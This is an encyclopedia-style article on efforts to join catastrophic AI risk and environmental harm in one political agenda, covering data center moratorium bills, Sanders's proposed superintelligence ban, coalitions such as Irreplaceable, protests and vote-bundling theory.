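# Joining catastrophic AI risk and environmental catastrophe in one political agenda

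## Two policy agendas and four ways of joining them

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or escapes human control, whether through misuse, accident or the system's own aims. Environmental catastrophe is severe, widespread damage to the climate or ecosystems that is hard to reverse. The two have mostly had separate experts, campaigners and laws, but since late 2025 some politicians and campaign groups have included both in the same bills, protests and coalitions. "Joined agenda" here means arguing for, campaigning for or legislating measures against both dangers together.

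Much of the anger at new AI data centers concerns noise, well water and local air pollution. These are environmental harms but not, by themselves, catastrophes, and a person can oppose a data center over its water use without holding any view on climate change.

### What each agenda asks for

The AI agenda mostly concerns frontier models, which are the most capable AI models and those close to them. Its mildest demands are for information. An incident-reporting rule, for example, requires a developer to tell the government when a model causes serious harm or nearly does. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a US House proposal that would add transparency duties and outside audits to such reporting. A stronger demand is for testing, in which evaluators check a model, usually before release, for dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a pathogen.

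Testing a model matters more if someone can act on a bad result. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would let the government block dangerous models. An earlier Senate draft combined the power to block with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). One of the December proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, contains a full licensing system. Under licensing, a developer can't release a model until an official approves it, whereas a power to block allows the release unless an official intervenes.

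Some campaigners want to stop AI development, at least for a time. In March 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More recently, according to *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office to demand that Google promise to stop releasing models if every other company agreed to stop too.

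The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, collects signatures for a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The ban would cover only superintelligence, and the institute maintained in its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that AI tools could still help solve pressing problems. The statement's list of concerns ranges from economic obsolescence to human extinction but does not include pollution or climate change.

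Environmental campaigners can draw on older instruments. Emission limits cap the greenhouse gases or other pollutants that a country, an industry or a single plant may release, and governments often combine them with support for clean energy. Pollution permits set how much a particular site may release into the air or water, and a data center that generates its own electricity with gas turbines may need one. Disclosure rules make operators publish what they use and emit. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill of March 2026, has the fullest list of disclosures for data centers. It would require the Department of Energy to report each site's water and energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater, cooling chemicals and noise. Siting rules, such as zoning and the stronger local veto, determine where a company may build and who can refuse it.

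An AI regulator assesses what a model can do, while an environmental regulator measures what a site emits. The environmental regulator has better units, since a ton of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere and nobody has a comparable unit for how dangerous a model is. Because they assess different things, either regulator could do its own job perfectly and miss the other's problem. A licensing office could approve a harmless model trained on coal power, and an environmental agency could approve a solar-powered site where a company trains a dangerous one.

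### One building, two concerns

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, physically connects the two agendas. To train a frontier model, a developer runs an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust the model's internal settings. No single chip could finish the work in a useful time, so the developer spreads it over many thousands of chips. These chips must constantly exchange results, which is fastest when they are close together, so training happens in large data centers. Running the finished model also requires chips.

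Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the operator has to remove with fans, circulating liquid or evaporating water to keep the equipment from failing. A large site therefore needs a high-capacity grid connection or its own generators, a cooling system that often draws on local water, and land for the halls and substations. Power demand roughly indicates how much computing a site does, and the U.S. Senate bill uses it in its definition. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts whose racks can take 20 kilowatts or more each, or whose cooling brings liquid to the hardware. A grid planner could use the same numbers to estimate the load on the local network.

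People care about data centers for different reasons. Those who worry about catastrophic AI risk want to control chips and data centers because these are expensive, physical and countable, whereas anyone can copy a training method as a file. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay that opposes mixing AI safety with other causes, includes compute governance (rules on who may use how much computing power, and for what) in the political work that the field cannot avoid. Neighbors of a proposed site worry about their wells, their electricity bills and the look of the countryside. Understanding AI reports that water is the most common objection in press accounts of local opposition. It considers that objection greatly exaggerated, but accepts that data centers use a lot of electricity.

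AI risk and environmental harm are physically linked, but only loosely. Cleaner power lowers a data center's emissions without changing how dangerous its models are, and better algorithms can make models more capable without more chips or electricity.

### Four ways to join them

The loosest way to join the two agendas is to list both dangers as threats to humanity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 Doomsday Clock statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, lists climate change and AI with nuclear war and the misuse of biotechnology. Philosophers of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential, have made similar lists for years. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) summarizes Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which lists both runaway climate change and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose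 aims conflict with human values. Listing the two together commits a writer to little, and the Bulletin still proposes separate remedies. It wants Congress to fund a rapid move away from fossil fuels, and it wants the United States, Russia and China to negotiate over AI in their militaries.

A second way is to campaign in one coalition. According to Understanding AI, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont is trying to unite AI safety advocates, opponents of local data centers and labor unions. Coalition partners share crowds, money and reputation, and each can keep its own demands.

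Legislators can also put both sets of demands into one bill, as separate provisions that pass or fail together. In June 2026, the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the House version of the moratorium bill, under which building could not resume until Congress passed wider legislation. The office said this legislation would cover the economic, environmental and safety impacts of AI.

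The tightest way to join the two agendas is to use one policy instrument for both. The main example is a data center moratorium, a legal halt to building or expanding data centers for a set time or until conditions are met. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) presents a single federal halt as a way both to slow AI development and to protect communities and the environment. Because one prohibition serves both purposes, a legislature cannot strike out the climate part and keep the AI part, as it could with separate provisions.

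Someone can favor one way of joining the agendas and reject another. A climate scientist might sign the Bulletin's statement and still want AI kept out of every climate bill. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* opposes shared campaigning, but its argument is compatible with a data center halt that supporters defend purely as a limit on compute. A town that votes for a moratorium to protect its aquifer adopts a policy some AI safety advocates want, without forming any alliance with them.

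### Issue linkage, bundling and the count of votes

Political scientists use the terms issue linkage and bundling for two ways of joining separate causes. Issue linkage makes progress on one issue depend on progress on another, in a negotiation, a coalition or a bill. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) describes the basic case, in which countries commit to negotiating an environmental issue and an economic one jointly. Bundling puts several policies into one package that voters or legislators accept or reject as a whole. A moratorium that lasts until Congress has passed both AI safety rules and climate rules for data centers links the issues, because passing only one set of rules does not end the moratorium. It also bundles them in a single vote.

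Lee's *Organizing for Issue Linkage* gives a simple example of how linkage widens a coalition. Most people in Country A oppose a trade deal, but many of them would accept it if Country B agreed to preserve an important forest. Talks that fail when they cover only trade can therefore succeed when they include the forest. Sebenius's *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983) showed that adding an issue can create or enlarge the range of deals that all parties would accept, but can also shrink or destroy it.

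The same holds for votes. Suppose 30 percent of voters want strict rules on AI, a different 30 percent want strict rules on data center pollution, and everyone else opposes both. Neither group has a majority alone, but if each accepts the other's rules in exchange for its own, the package has 60 percent support. It keeps its majority only if it loses fewer than 10 points, which is one in six of the combined supporters, or one in three of either group if all the defectors come from the same side. Overlap between the groups also reduces support, because a voter who wants both sets of rules counts only once, so the overlap and the defections together must total less than 10 points. Under a three-fifths rule, which the US Senate has long applied to ending debate on most bills, any defection or overlap would defeat the package.

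A bundle can also grow too large to pass. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020) discusses an example with three voters and three proposals, each of which gives a different voter a gain of 3 and the other two a loss of 2 each. Voted on separately, each proposal fails by two votes to one. A bill combining two of them passes because their backers each gain 3 − 2 = 1, although the third voter loses 4 and the group is worse off overall. A bill combining all three leaves each voter with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so everyone votes no. The American moratorium bill runs this risk because it adds conditions on jobs, subsidies and union labor to those on safety and the environment.

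Even if the bundle passes, it may not last. *Logrolling* (Miller 1999), an encyclopedia entry on the trading of political support, calls the usual result a "coalition of minorities" and explains why it tends to break up. Opponents can propose removing a single item, which would benefit everyone except that item's backers. Members who voted for a joint bill only because of AI would therefore be tempted to support an amendment that dropped its climate conditions.

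Partners also have to believe they will get their half of the bargain. Lee collected the positions of thirty-two environmental groups on American trade deals with environmental clauses between 2002 and 2023, and found that the groups split over the same deals. Those with extensive ties to intergovernmental organizations, which could help them detect violations and press for enforcement, tended to support the deals. Groups without such ties, including the Sierra Club, tended to oppose them.

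Experiments disagree on whether combining policies increases public support. A study led by Renae Marshall, which UC Santa Barbara summarized in *Climate change policies lose popularity*, found that pairing climate policies with other policies can reduce support for them. *Can policy packaging increase public support for costly policies?* reports that packaging increased support in a choice experiment on vehicle emissions with 2,034 Swiss citizens, but the added measures were meant to soften the main policy's side effects. Pollution rules don't reduce the costs of licensing AI models, so the Swiss result is weak evidence for joining the two agendas.

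### The main positions

Advocates of a single movement hold that the same companies drive both dangers and that neither camp can restrain them alone. Others would keep the protest movements separate but have governments manage both dangers as global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of serious harm to human well-being worldwide. Separatists want AI safety to stay clear of every other cause, chiefly because they fear polarization, in which an issue comes to divide people along party lines. Other critics think only one of the dangers is real, or neither. Much of the disagreement is about the factual questions of whether a joint package attracts more people than it drives away and whether limits on data centers make AI safer as well as cleaner. The rest is about how to design laws and whether one law can serve two purposes well.

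## The American coalition, from data center protests to a demand to freeze AI

The American campaign against data centers grew out of local planning disputes over water, electricity bills and land. On September 23, 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000, to oppose a billion-dollar project reportedly meant for Meta. Understanding AI reports that more than a hundred people spoke against it and that almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. The meeting ran past 2 a.m. In November the township adopted a six-month moratorium, and the backers later withdrew the project.

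People worried about catastrophic AI risk had never drawn crowds on that scale. Stop the AI Race, a march of about 200 people that the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi organized in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, was the largest AI safety protest the country had seen. Earlier ones had attracted about 25. AI safety campaigners therefore had a clear reason to want data center opponents as allies. The benefit to the opponents is less obvious, since they were already stopping projects without help from people who fear superintelligence.

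### The environmental groups' first letter

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, turned the local objections into a national demand. It called for a halt to new data centers in October 2025, and in December it led more than 230 organizations in a letter asking Congress for one. In the letter, quoted in FedScoop's *Environmental groups to Congress*, the groups described the spread of data centers as one of the biggest environmental and social threats of this generation and blamed it for rising energy demand, more fossil fuel pollution, strained water supplies and higher electricity prices. They warned that if the number of data centers tripled in five years, the sites could use as much electricity as 30 million households and as much water as 18.5 million.

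AI itself was a secondary complaint. The groups wrote that the damage from data centers "compounds" AI's effects on society, which they listed as lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration. FedScoop quotes no passage about catastrophic AI risk. The groups did cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, but for his prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Wenonah Hauter, who runs Food & Water Watch, used "existential threat" in a press release to mean a threat to communities struggling with utility bills.

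The groups wanted the halt to last until regulations protected communities, families, health and the environment from the industry. Congress could meet that condition with rules on power, water and siting while leaving frontier models unregulated.

### Sanders changes the order of the reasons

Senator Bernie Sanders came to the data center issue through concern about AI's effect on jobs. In October 2025, his office published a report warning that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, according to Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Late that year, he became the first member of Congress to back a data center moratorium. Most of the Democrats whom reporters asked about it at the time rejected the idea, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*.

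Sanders's early argument was mainly about work and power. In remarks reported by The Independent, he asked how people without jobs would get the income to feed their families, and whether Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Peter Thiel lost any sleep over working people. At an event in California with Rep. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley, he repeated his call for a moratorium, which *Slow this thing down*, a news report republished by his Senate office, described as a way to "slow down the revolution". Food & Water Watch objected to the data centers themselves, while Sanders mostly saw opposing them as a way to slow AI.

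Sanders made the difference explicit on February 23, 2026, after Denver's mayor announced a city moratorium. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, he first agreed with local officials about land, water and electricity costs, then wrote that environmental concerns "are not the only reasons to support a moratorium." He added that AI would probably eliminate tens of millions of jobs, and that some experts feared it could soon become smarter than humans and escape their control.

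A month later, on March 25, Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their moratorium bill, which Sanders's office presented as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The announcement set three conditions for ending the moratorium. The first was that AI be safe, and the second was that workers get a fair share of the economic gains. Damage to the environment came last, in a third condition that also covered electricity prices and harm to communities. The U.S. Senate draft opens its findings with experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". The announcement also cited the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, along with recent remarks by Amodei and by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that they would favor slowing down or pausing if others did too.

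Ocasio-Cortez defended the same bill for other reasons. She spoke of rising electric bills, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and immigration agents using AI for surveillance. She also mentioned the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but none of her examples involved AI escaping human control or killing people on a large scale. The two sponsors could back the bill without agreeing on which reason mattered more.

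One forecaster quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI put the proposal's chances of passing a Republican Congress at "less than zero". The newsletter suggests the proposal could still serve as a rallying point, because it offered neighbors of proposed sites an immediate halt and gave advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights some leverage over whatever law would end the halt. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, did not endorse the proposal but said it reflected a "real concern people have".

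### The second letter

By June 2026 the environmental coalition had more than doubled. Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) announced a new letter to Congress signed by more than 520 groups, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, and groups from outside the environmental movement such as Americans for Financial Reform and Good Jobs First. The same day, campaigners launched a permanent coalition through which national organizations would lend members and resources to state and local fights.

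The central passage of the new letter repeated the December wording almost exactly, and again listed only job losses, instability and economic concentration as effects of AI on society. Representatives of eight groups also explained their support in their own words, and none mentioned loss of control or mass death. MediaJustice objected that developers disproportionately choose low-income areas and communities of color for data centers. The policy advisor for GreenLatinos said the AI boom "is not an abstraction" but a matter of dirty air, depleted rivers and higher bills. The Pennsylvania branch of Physicians for Social Responsibility asked for a precautionary approach. Many AI safety advocates reason the same way, but the physicians' group applied the approach to public health, the electric grid and water.

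The announcement mentioned the moratorium bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez but not its AI safety provisions. So three months after the two sponsors had put human safety first among their conditions, the largest bloc of organizations campaigning for a national halt still defended the halt as a data center policy.

### Climate organizers found an AI group

Individual climate organizers drove the change more than their organizations did. On August 28, 2026, a new group called Irreplaceable launched to win federal AI regulation. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) lists the founders as several climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions. The group's executive director, Phil Aroneanu, co-founded the climate campaign 350.org and spent two decades on climate and democracy campaigns, according to Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026), a page advertising his talk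 during New York's Climate Week. The organizers presented the environmental and labor stories of AI as one story, in which a few billionaires try to concentrate wealth and power.

Other 350.org veterans made similar moves. In August Jon Warnow, another co-founder, became executive director of Humans in Control (2026). The group was founded that January, and its main goal is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Bill McKibben, 350.org's best-known founder, devoted an issue of his climate newsletter to AI in October. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) cited the pollution and electricity use of data centers, the threat to jobs, and the view of many people inside AI companies that the technology might kill most or all of humanity. He wrote that these seemed like good reasons to "pull the plug" on AI, as far as anyone still can. He still ranked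 the greenhouse effect as by far the biggest threat to the world.

Irreplaceable sums up its aims as a say, a stake and a slowdown. By a slowdown it means keeping companies from building AI that endangers the survival of "humans and the planet", a phrase its careers page also uses about superintelligence. The phrase is ambiguous because climate campaigners also talk about saving the planet, but they mean from emissions. Here the planet is something an advanced AI system might destroy, and a group could work to prevent that without asking for a power plant to close.

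Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a goal of binding rules on AI by January 1, 2030. The group wants to spend 2026 building a base among people already angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children. In 2027 it would bring climate organizations together with labor, consumer and child safety groups to write a shared federal agenda on AI. It would press every candidate in the 2028 elections to endorse that agenda, then push the new president and Congress to legislate within their first hundred days.

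The plan only outlines the legislation, which would protect workers and families, defend people's freedoms, and take a hard line against catastrophic risk. The outline contains no measure on emissions, energy or water. Climate organizations could still add one to the agenda in 2027, but under the current plan, they are being asked to bring their members into a campaign whose stated goals are about AI.

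### The walkout of October 20

Irreplaceable's first national action was a walkout from colleges and workplaces on October 20, with the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its recruitment page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, invokes the nuclear freeze campaign and its 1982 demonstration of a million people in New York's Central Park. The page accuses AI companies of "wrecking our climate" and, in the same passage, says that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all". It supports the claim about what AI's builders believe with quotations from current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, including both chief executives, but offers no comparable support for the climate claim.

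The group listed 18 partners at first and later 22. They came from these fields:

| Field | Partners |
|---|---|
| Climate and environment | Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Climate Defenders, Campus Climate Network |
| Risks from advanced AI | Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control, Evitable |
| Labor and consumer protection | National Nurses United, Public Citizen |
| Youth politics | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future |
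| Community organizing and civil rights | Make the Road States, Popular Democracy in Action, 18 Million Rising, New York Communities for Change, Center for Organizing |
| Women's rights | Women's March, UltraViolet |
| Other campaigns | Everyday People, Schools Drop ICE, Generation Common Good |

Food & Water Watch is the most telling supporter. The public passages of its two letters to Congress had not mentioned that AI might kill people on a large scale, but its name now appeared on a page that featured this risk prominently. It could accept the demand for its own reasons, because a freeze on AI would presumably reduce the need for new data centers. The support of Sunrise Movement, a youth climate organization, is harder to interpret. Weigel (2026), in *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves*, observed in March that Sunrise barely talked any more about the climate program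 that had made it famous and was focusing on other disputes within the Democratic Party. Its support for an AI freeze may therefore be weak evidence of what climate voters want.

Only seven of the 22 partners work mainly on the environment or on AI risk. Most of the others are general progressive organizations, and the speakers' subjects were also broad. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) reported beforehand that the Boston speakers planned to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety.

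The walkout took place in many locations, but turnout was small at the sites where reporters gave numbers. KQED counted rallies in 50 cities and campuses, including Los Angeles and New York. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, where an organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke and one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City. The March protest in San Francisco, which had a much narrower list of demands, was several times larger than the October one there. A Tuesday walkout spread over 50 places will naturally draw smaller crowds than a single Saturday march, but two months after its launch, Irreplaceable had not come close to matching the turnout that a proposed data center can bring to a township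 meeting.

### Who pays for it

Critics questioned the group's origins and funding within a week of its launch. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026), an article on the cryptocurrency news site Protos, questioned whether Irreplaceable was the grassroots movement it appeared to be. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and its donors have long been major funders of AI safety. Wise pointed out that Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Irreplaceable, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that effective altruists have funded. The founder of an AI safety fellowship had described Irreplaceable as originating from the Center. Wise added that the group disclosed no donors and was offering student organizers $2,000 a week to coordinate walkouts at more than 100 colleges. A skeptic cited in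 the article called the campaign astroturf, meaning a paid effort disguised as a popular one.

Some of Wise's criticism is weak. He brings up Sam Bankman-Fried, a former effective altruist convicted of fraud, but shows no connection between him and Irreplaceable, and unions and climate groups also normally pay organizers. The link to the Center for AI Safety matters more. If AI safety donors started or largely funded the group, its list of environmental partners is more a sign that the AI safety movement is recruiting environmentalists than that the two movements are converging. Both may be partly true, since the founders who came from the climate movement have real experience there. A list of donors would help settle the question.

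The published defense covers AI safety campaigns in general. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) conceded that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and that any powerful interest deserves skepticism. But it argued that industry insiders and political groups were spreading the accusation that the campaign was bought because they wanted AI left unregulated. Johnston may well be right about their motives, but those motives have no bearing on who funds Irreplaceable.

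AI safety groups may also have money to offer their partners. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October, AI safety campaign funds had become a major source of money in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a fund that started with more than $100 million from technology investors to discourage AI regulation, took in no new donations in the third quarter. In return for funding, data center opponents could provide the people that the AI safety camp lacks.

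### Where the partners parted

The two camps did not always support the same candidates. In North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam's challenge to the sitting Democrat, Valerie Foushee. Foushee, whose backers included a campaign fund led by the prominent AI safety advocate Brad Carson, narrowly won the primary in March. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's House seat against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. Wiener had written SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and few American politicians are as closely identified with catastrophic AI risk. Understanding AI cites both contests as evidence that the two camps do not automatically support each other. But candidates differ on much besides AI, and a group can back a safety-minded incumbent without opposing the left.

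Joint protests have caused friction too. On February 28 the AI safety group Pause AI marched in Britain with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended because he believes AI threatens humanity's survival, complained of a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" that he did not want to lend weight to. He favored alliances on points of common interest but felt that the other group was not cooperating with him. Some on the labor left are also uncomfortable. Brian Merchant, who writes about labor and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's remarks on existential risk were "alienating" to some people there, where many think companies exaggerate what AI can do. These are only two people's accounts, but they suggest a basic disagreement. AI safety advocates are alarmed because they believe AI is advancing very fast, while some of their potential partners think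 that belief is industry marketing.

Ambitious politicians made the same separation more quietly. On September 3, 2026, Sanders announced a second bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Before the midterms, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates for president whether they supported his call to stop building machines that humans cannot control. None of them embraced it, hardly any criticized it, and about half did not reply. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to an objection when he asked what would follow a pause.

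A halt to data centers was easier to support. Khanna backed one in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Ocasio-Cortez was leading the House version of the moratorium bill, but her chief of staff declined to comment on stopping AI development. Outside the presidential field, the Republican nominees for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania each supported some form of pause on data centers, as did the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio. New York had already enacted a one-year moratorium on the largest sites. All these politicians could adopt the part of Sanders's program that voters were demanding locally without adopting the part about superintelligence.

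### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and on December 2 Sanders gave a Senate speech declaring AI a national emergency. The declaration had no legal force, since only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act. Sanders said that AI might "escape human control and threaten the very existence of humanity" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The other dangers Giella reports are to the economy, jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being. Giella mentions water and electricity only as services that AI-assisted cyberattacks might cut off, whereas a year earlier environmental groups had been warning that data centers would use too much of both.

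Sanders now used opposition to data centers as support for banning a kind of software. He called the success of local ballot measures restricting data centers an "unmistakable message" that Congress should listen to the public about AI. Some of the people who voted for those measures would no doubt agree with him, but they were voting only on whether to restrict construction.

*Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes Sanders's speech as a political playbook for the 2028 elections, with human survival at its center. In the new Congress, Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has backed similar proposals. Curi mentions no plan to reintroduce the data center moratorium. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so both would have to start again in January 2027.

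Other Democrats are preparing many bills on both AI systems and data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), which cites lawmakers, congressional aides and advocates. It is not yet clear whether these will be separate bills or joint packages. The majority will let Democrats decide which bills get a vote and which executives have to testify. Sanders is in line to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, where he could hold his own hearings. His superintelligence bill, however, went to the Commerce Committee in September and has not moved since. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. Any bill that passes both houses will need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority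 in each house to override a veto.

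## The case for one movement

Supporters of a single movement give four main reasons. They argue that the same companies cause both dangers, and that AI safety advocates are too few to win without partners. They also expect a halt to data centers to give every partner something to bargain with, and they think climate campaigners know how to run long campaigns against global risks. Some of these reasons would justify a permanent coalition or even a joint bill, but others justify little more than a shared march or some advice.

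### The same companies

Naomi Klein, a Canadian writer on corporate power and climate change, gives the fullest account of the common cause. In *Reframing Impact*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, Klein (2026) started from the competition between AI companies. Several are pursuing the same goal, so each builds its own enormous data centers and feeds them much the same data. Klein found this unimaginably wasteful and did not see how anyone could make it sustainable.

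Klein's larger claim is that tech companies, fossil fuel companies and governments now support one another like the legs of a "three-legged stool". Gas producers had begun to panic, she said, because solar power had become cheaper than gas and countries such as India, Pakistan and China were getting serious about renewables. Data centers gave the producers a new market, which Donald Trump could not create by repealing climate rules or leaving the Paris climate agreement. The tech companies need customers too. Klein thinks neither individuals nor businesses will pay what AI really costs, so governments, including their police and armed forces, make up the shortfall.

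If Klein is right, a climate group that fights individual gas plants but ignores AI leaves the plants' newest large customer in place. That is a good reason for climate groups to campaign against data centers. The plan for the *Unplug AI Week of Action*, a series of protests in New York in September 2026, was to show that "Big Tech is a climate villain" and to weaken the companies' political and economic power.

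AI safety advocates can use less of Klein's account. She mocked the companies' ambition to "summon a digital god" but did not suggest that they might succeed. If customers didn't want AI, the building boom would end when investors lost patience. AI safety advocates, by contrast, worry because they expect AI systems to work, sell well and keep improving. But the two sides want some of the same things. Klein favors small, specialized AI systems trained on carefully chosen data for purposes such as medical research, and the Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would still allow such tools.

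Astra Taylor, an organizer who wrote a 2026 book with Klein, includes extinction in the common cause without accepting the forecasts. In The New Republic's *How Opposing Data Centers Can Save Democracy* (2026), she dismissed much of what executives say about superintelligence as science fiction. She said Dario Amodei and Elon Musk both put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at 20 to 25 percent. She doubted their machines were that good but believed they found the risk acceptable. People can object to that willingness to take the risk whether they think the true figure is 50 percent or close to zero. Sanders made a similar connection in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, quoting the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's warning that "we're playing with fire" and then blaming "a handful of billionaires" for rushing ahead without democratic accountability.

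Opposition to unaccountable power can therefore unite a coalition, because the members don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is. But it is a poor basis for a joint bill, because deciding who should control AI does not settle what the law should forbid. A democratic government could approve a dangerous model or build one itself. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) calls the concentration of wealth and power in tech companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". Its remedies include a tax on AI computation and publicly controlled AI. The tax would make companies pay for some of their environmental damage and might slow training a little, but a public model as capable as the frontier models would presumably be just as hard to control.

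The tie between tech companies and fossil fuels may not last, either. In *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, a May 2026 Democracy Now! interview, Taylor conceded that companies could run data centers on renewable power, and said they don't because they are racing to control the industry. *Pausing isn't policy*, an Asterisk essay by the policy advocate Nat Purser, mentions that the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large environmental group, recently supported its first nuclear project, meant to power a data center. If more companies switch to clean power, climate groups will have less reason to oppose them, but the companies' models will be as dangerous as before.

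### Too few to win alone

AI safety advocates have traditionally preferred to work from the inside, as researchers in AI companies, as officials or in think tanks. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, calls this an inside game and lists some of its results, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the British government's AI Security Institute and testing requirements in the EU AI Act. But gains that depend on a few sympathetic officials can be lost when those officials leave. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law.

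A later essay, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, argues for recruiting ordinary people. In it, Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, says that AI safety can never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, and he blames the underlying problems on a set of unaccountable investors and executives. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants advocates to approach the subject by "side roads." He imagines an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about AI at his office and a teenager is using ChatGPT for unknown purposes, while a developer builds a data center behind the neighborhood school.

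Three British protests in late 2026 give a rough idea of how many people these causes can mobilize. Over 6,000 people marched in Edinburgh on November 14 over electricity bills, damage to the climate and the power of tech billionaires, according to Stanners (2026) in *Thousands march to stop AI data centres*, a post for Friends of the Earth Scotland. A week later, about 1,000 people attended a London rally that the AI safety group PauseAI described as its largest to date, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. On December 5, hundreds joined a march through London by the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug, with demands about both AI and data centers.

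The December march was not the biggest, although it should have been if combining causes simply added their supporters together. The comparison is crude, because the cities and organizers differed and Londoners had marched only two weeks before. But 20 local campaigns backed the Edinburgh march, many of them fighting a particular site, and people with a data center planned nearby may not turn out for a general protest against AI. The December march also did not fully join the two agendas. One placard slogan was "Stop AI before it stops us", but Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage among its reasons and does not mention extinction.

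Both Transformer essays quote people who think a mass movement would be a mistake. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that AI safety would become an "omnicause" and that any resulting law would leave out extinction risk. He points out that demands that attract crowds, such as data center moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, expects the field's allies to be passionate but to understand the problem poorly, and gives arguments over data centers' water use as an example.

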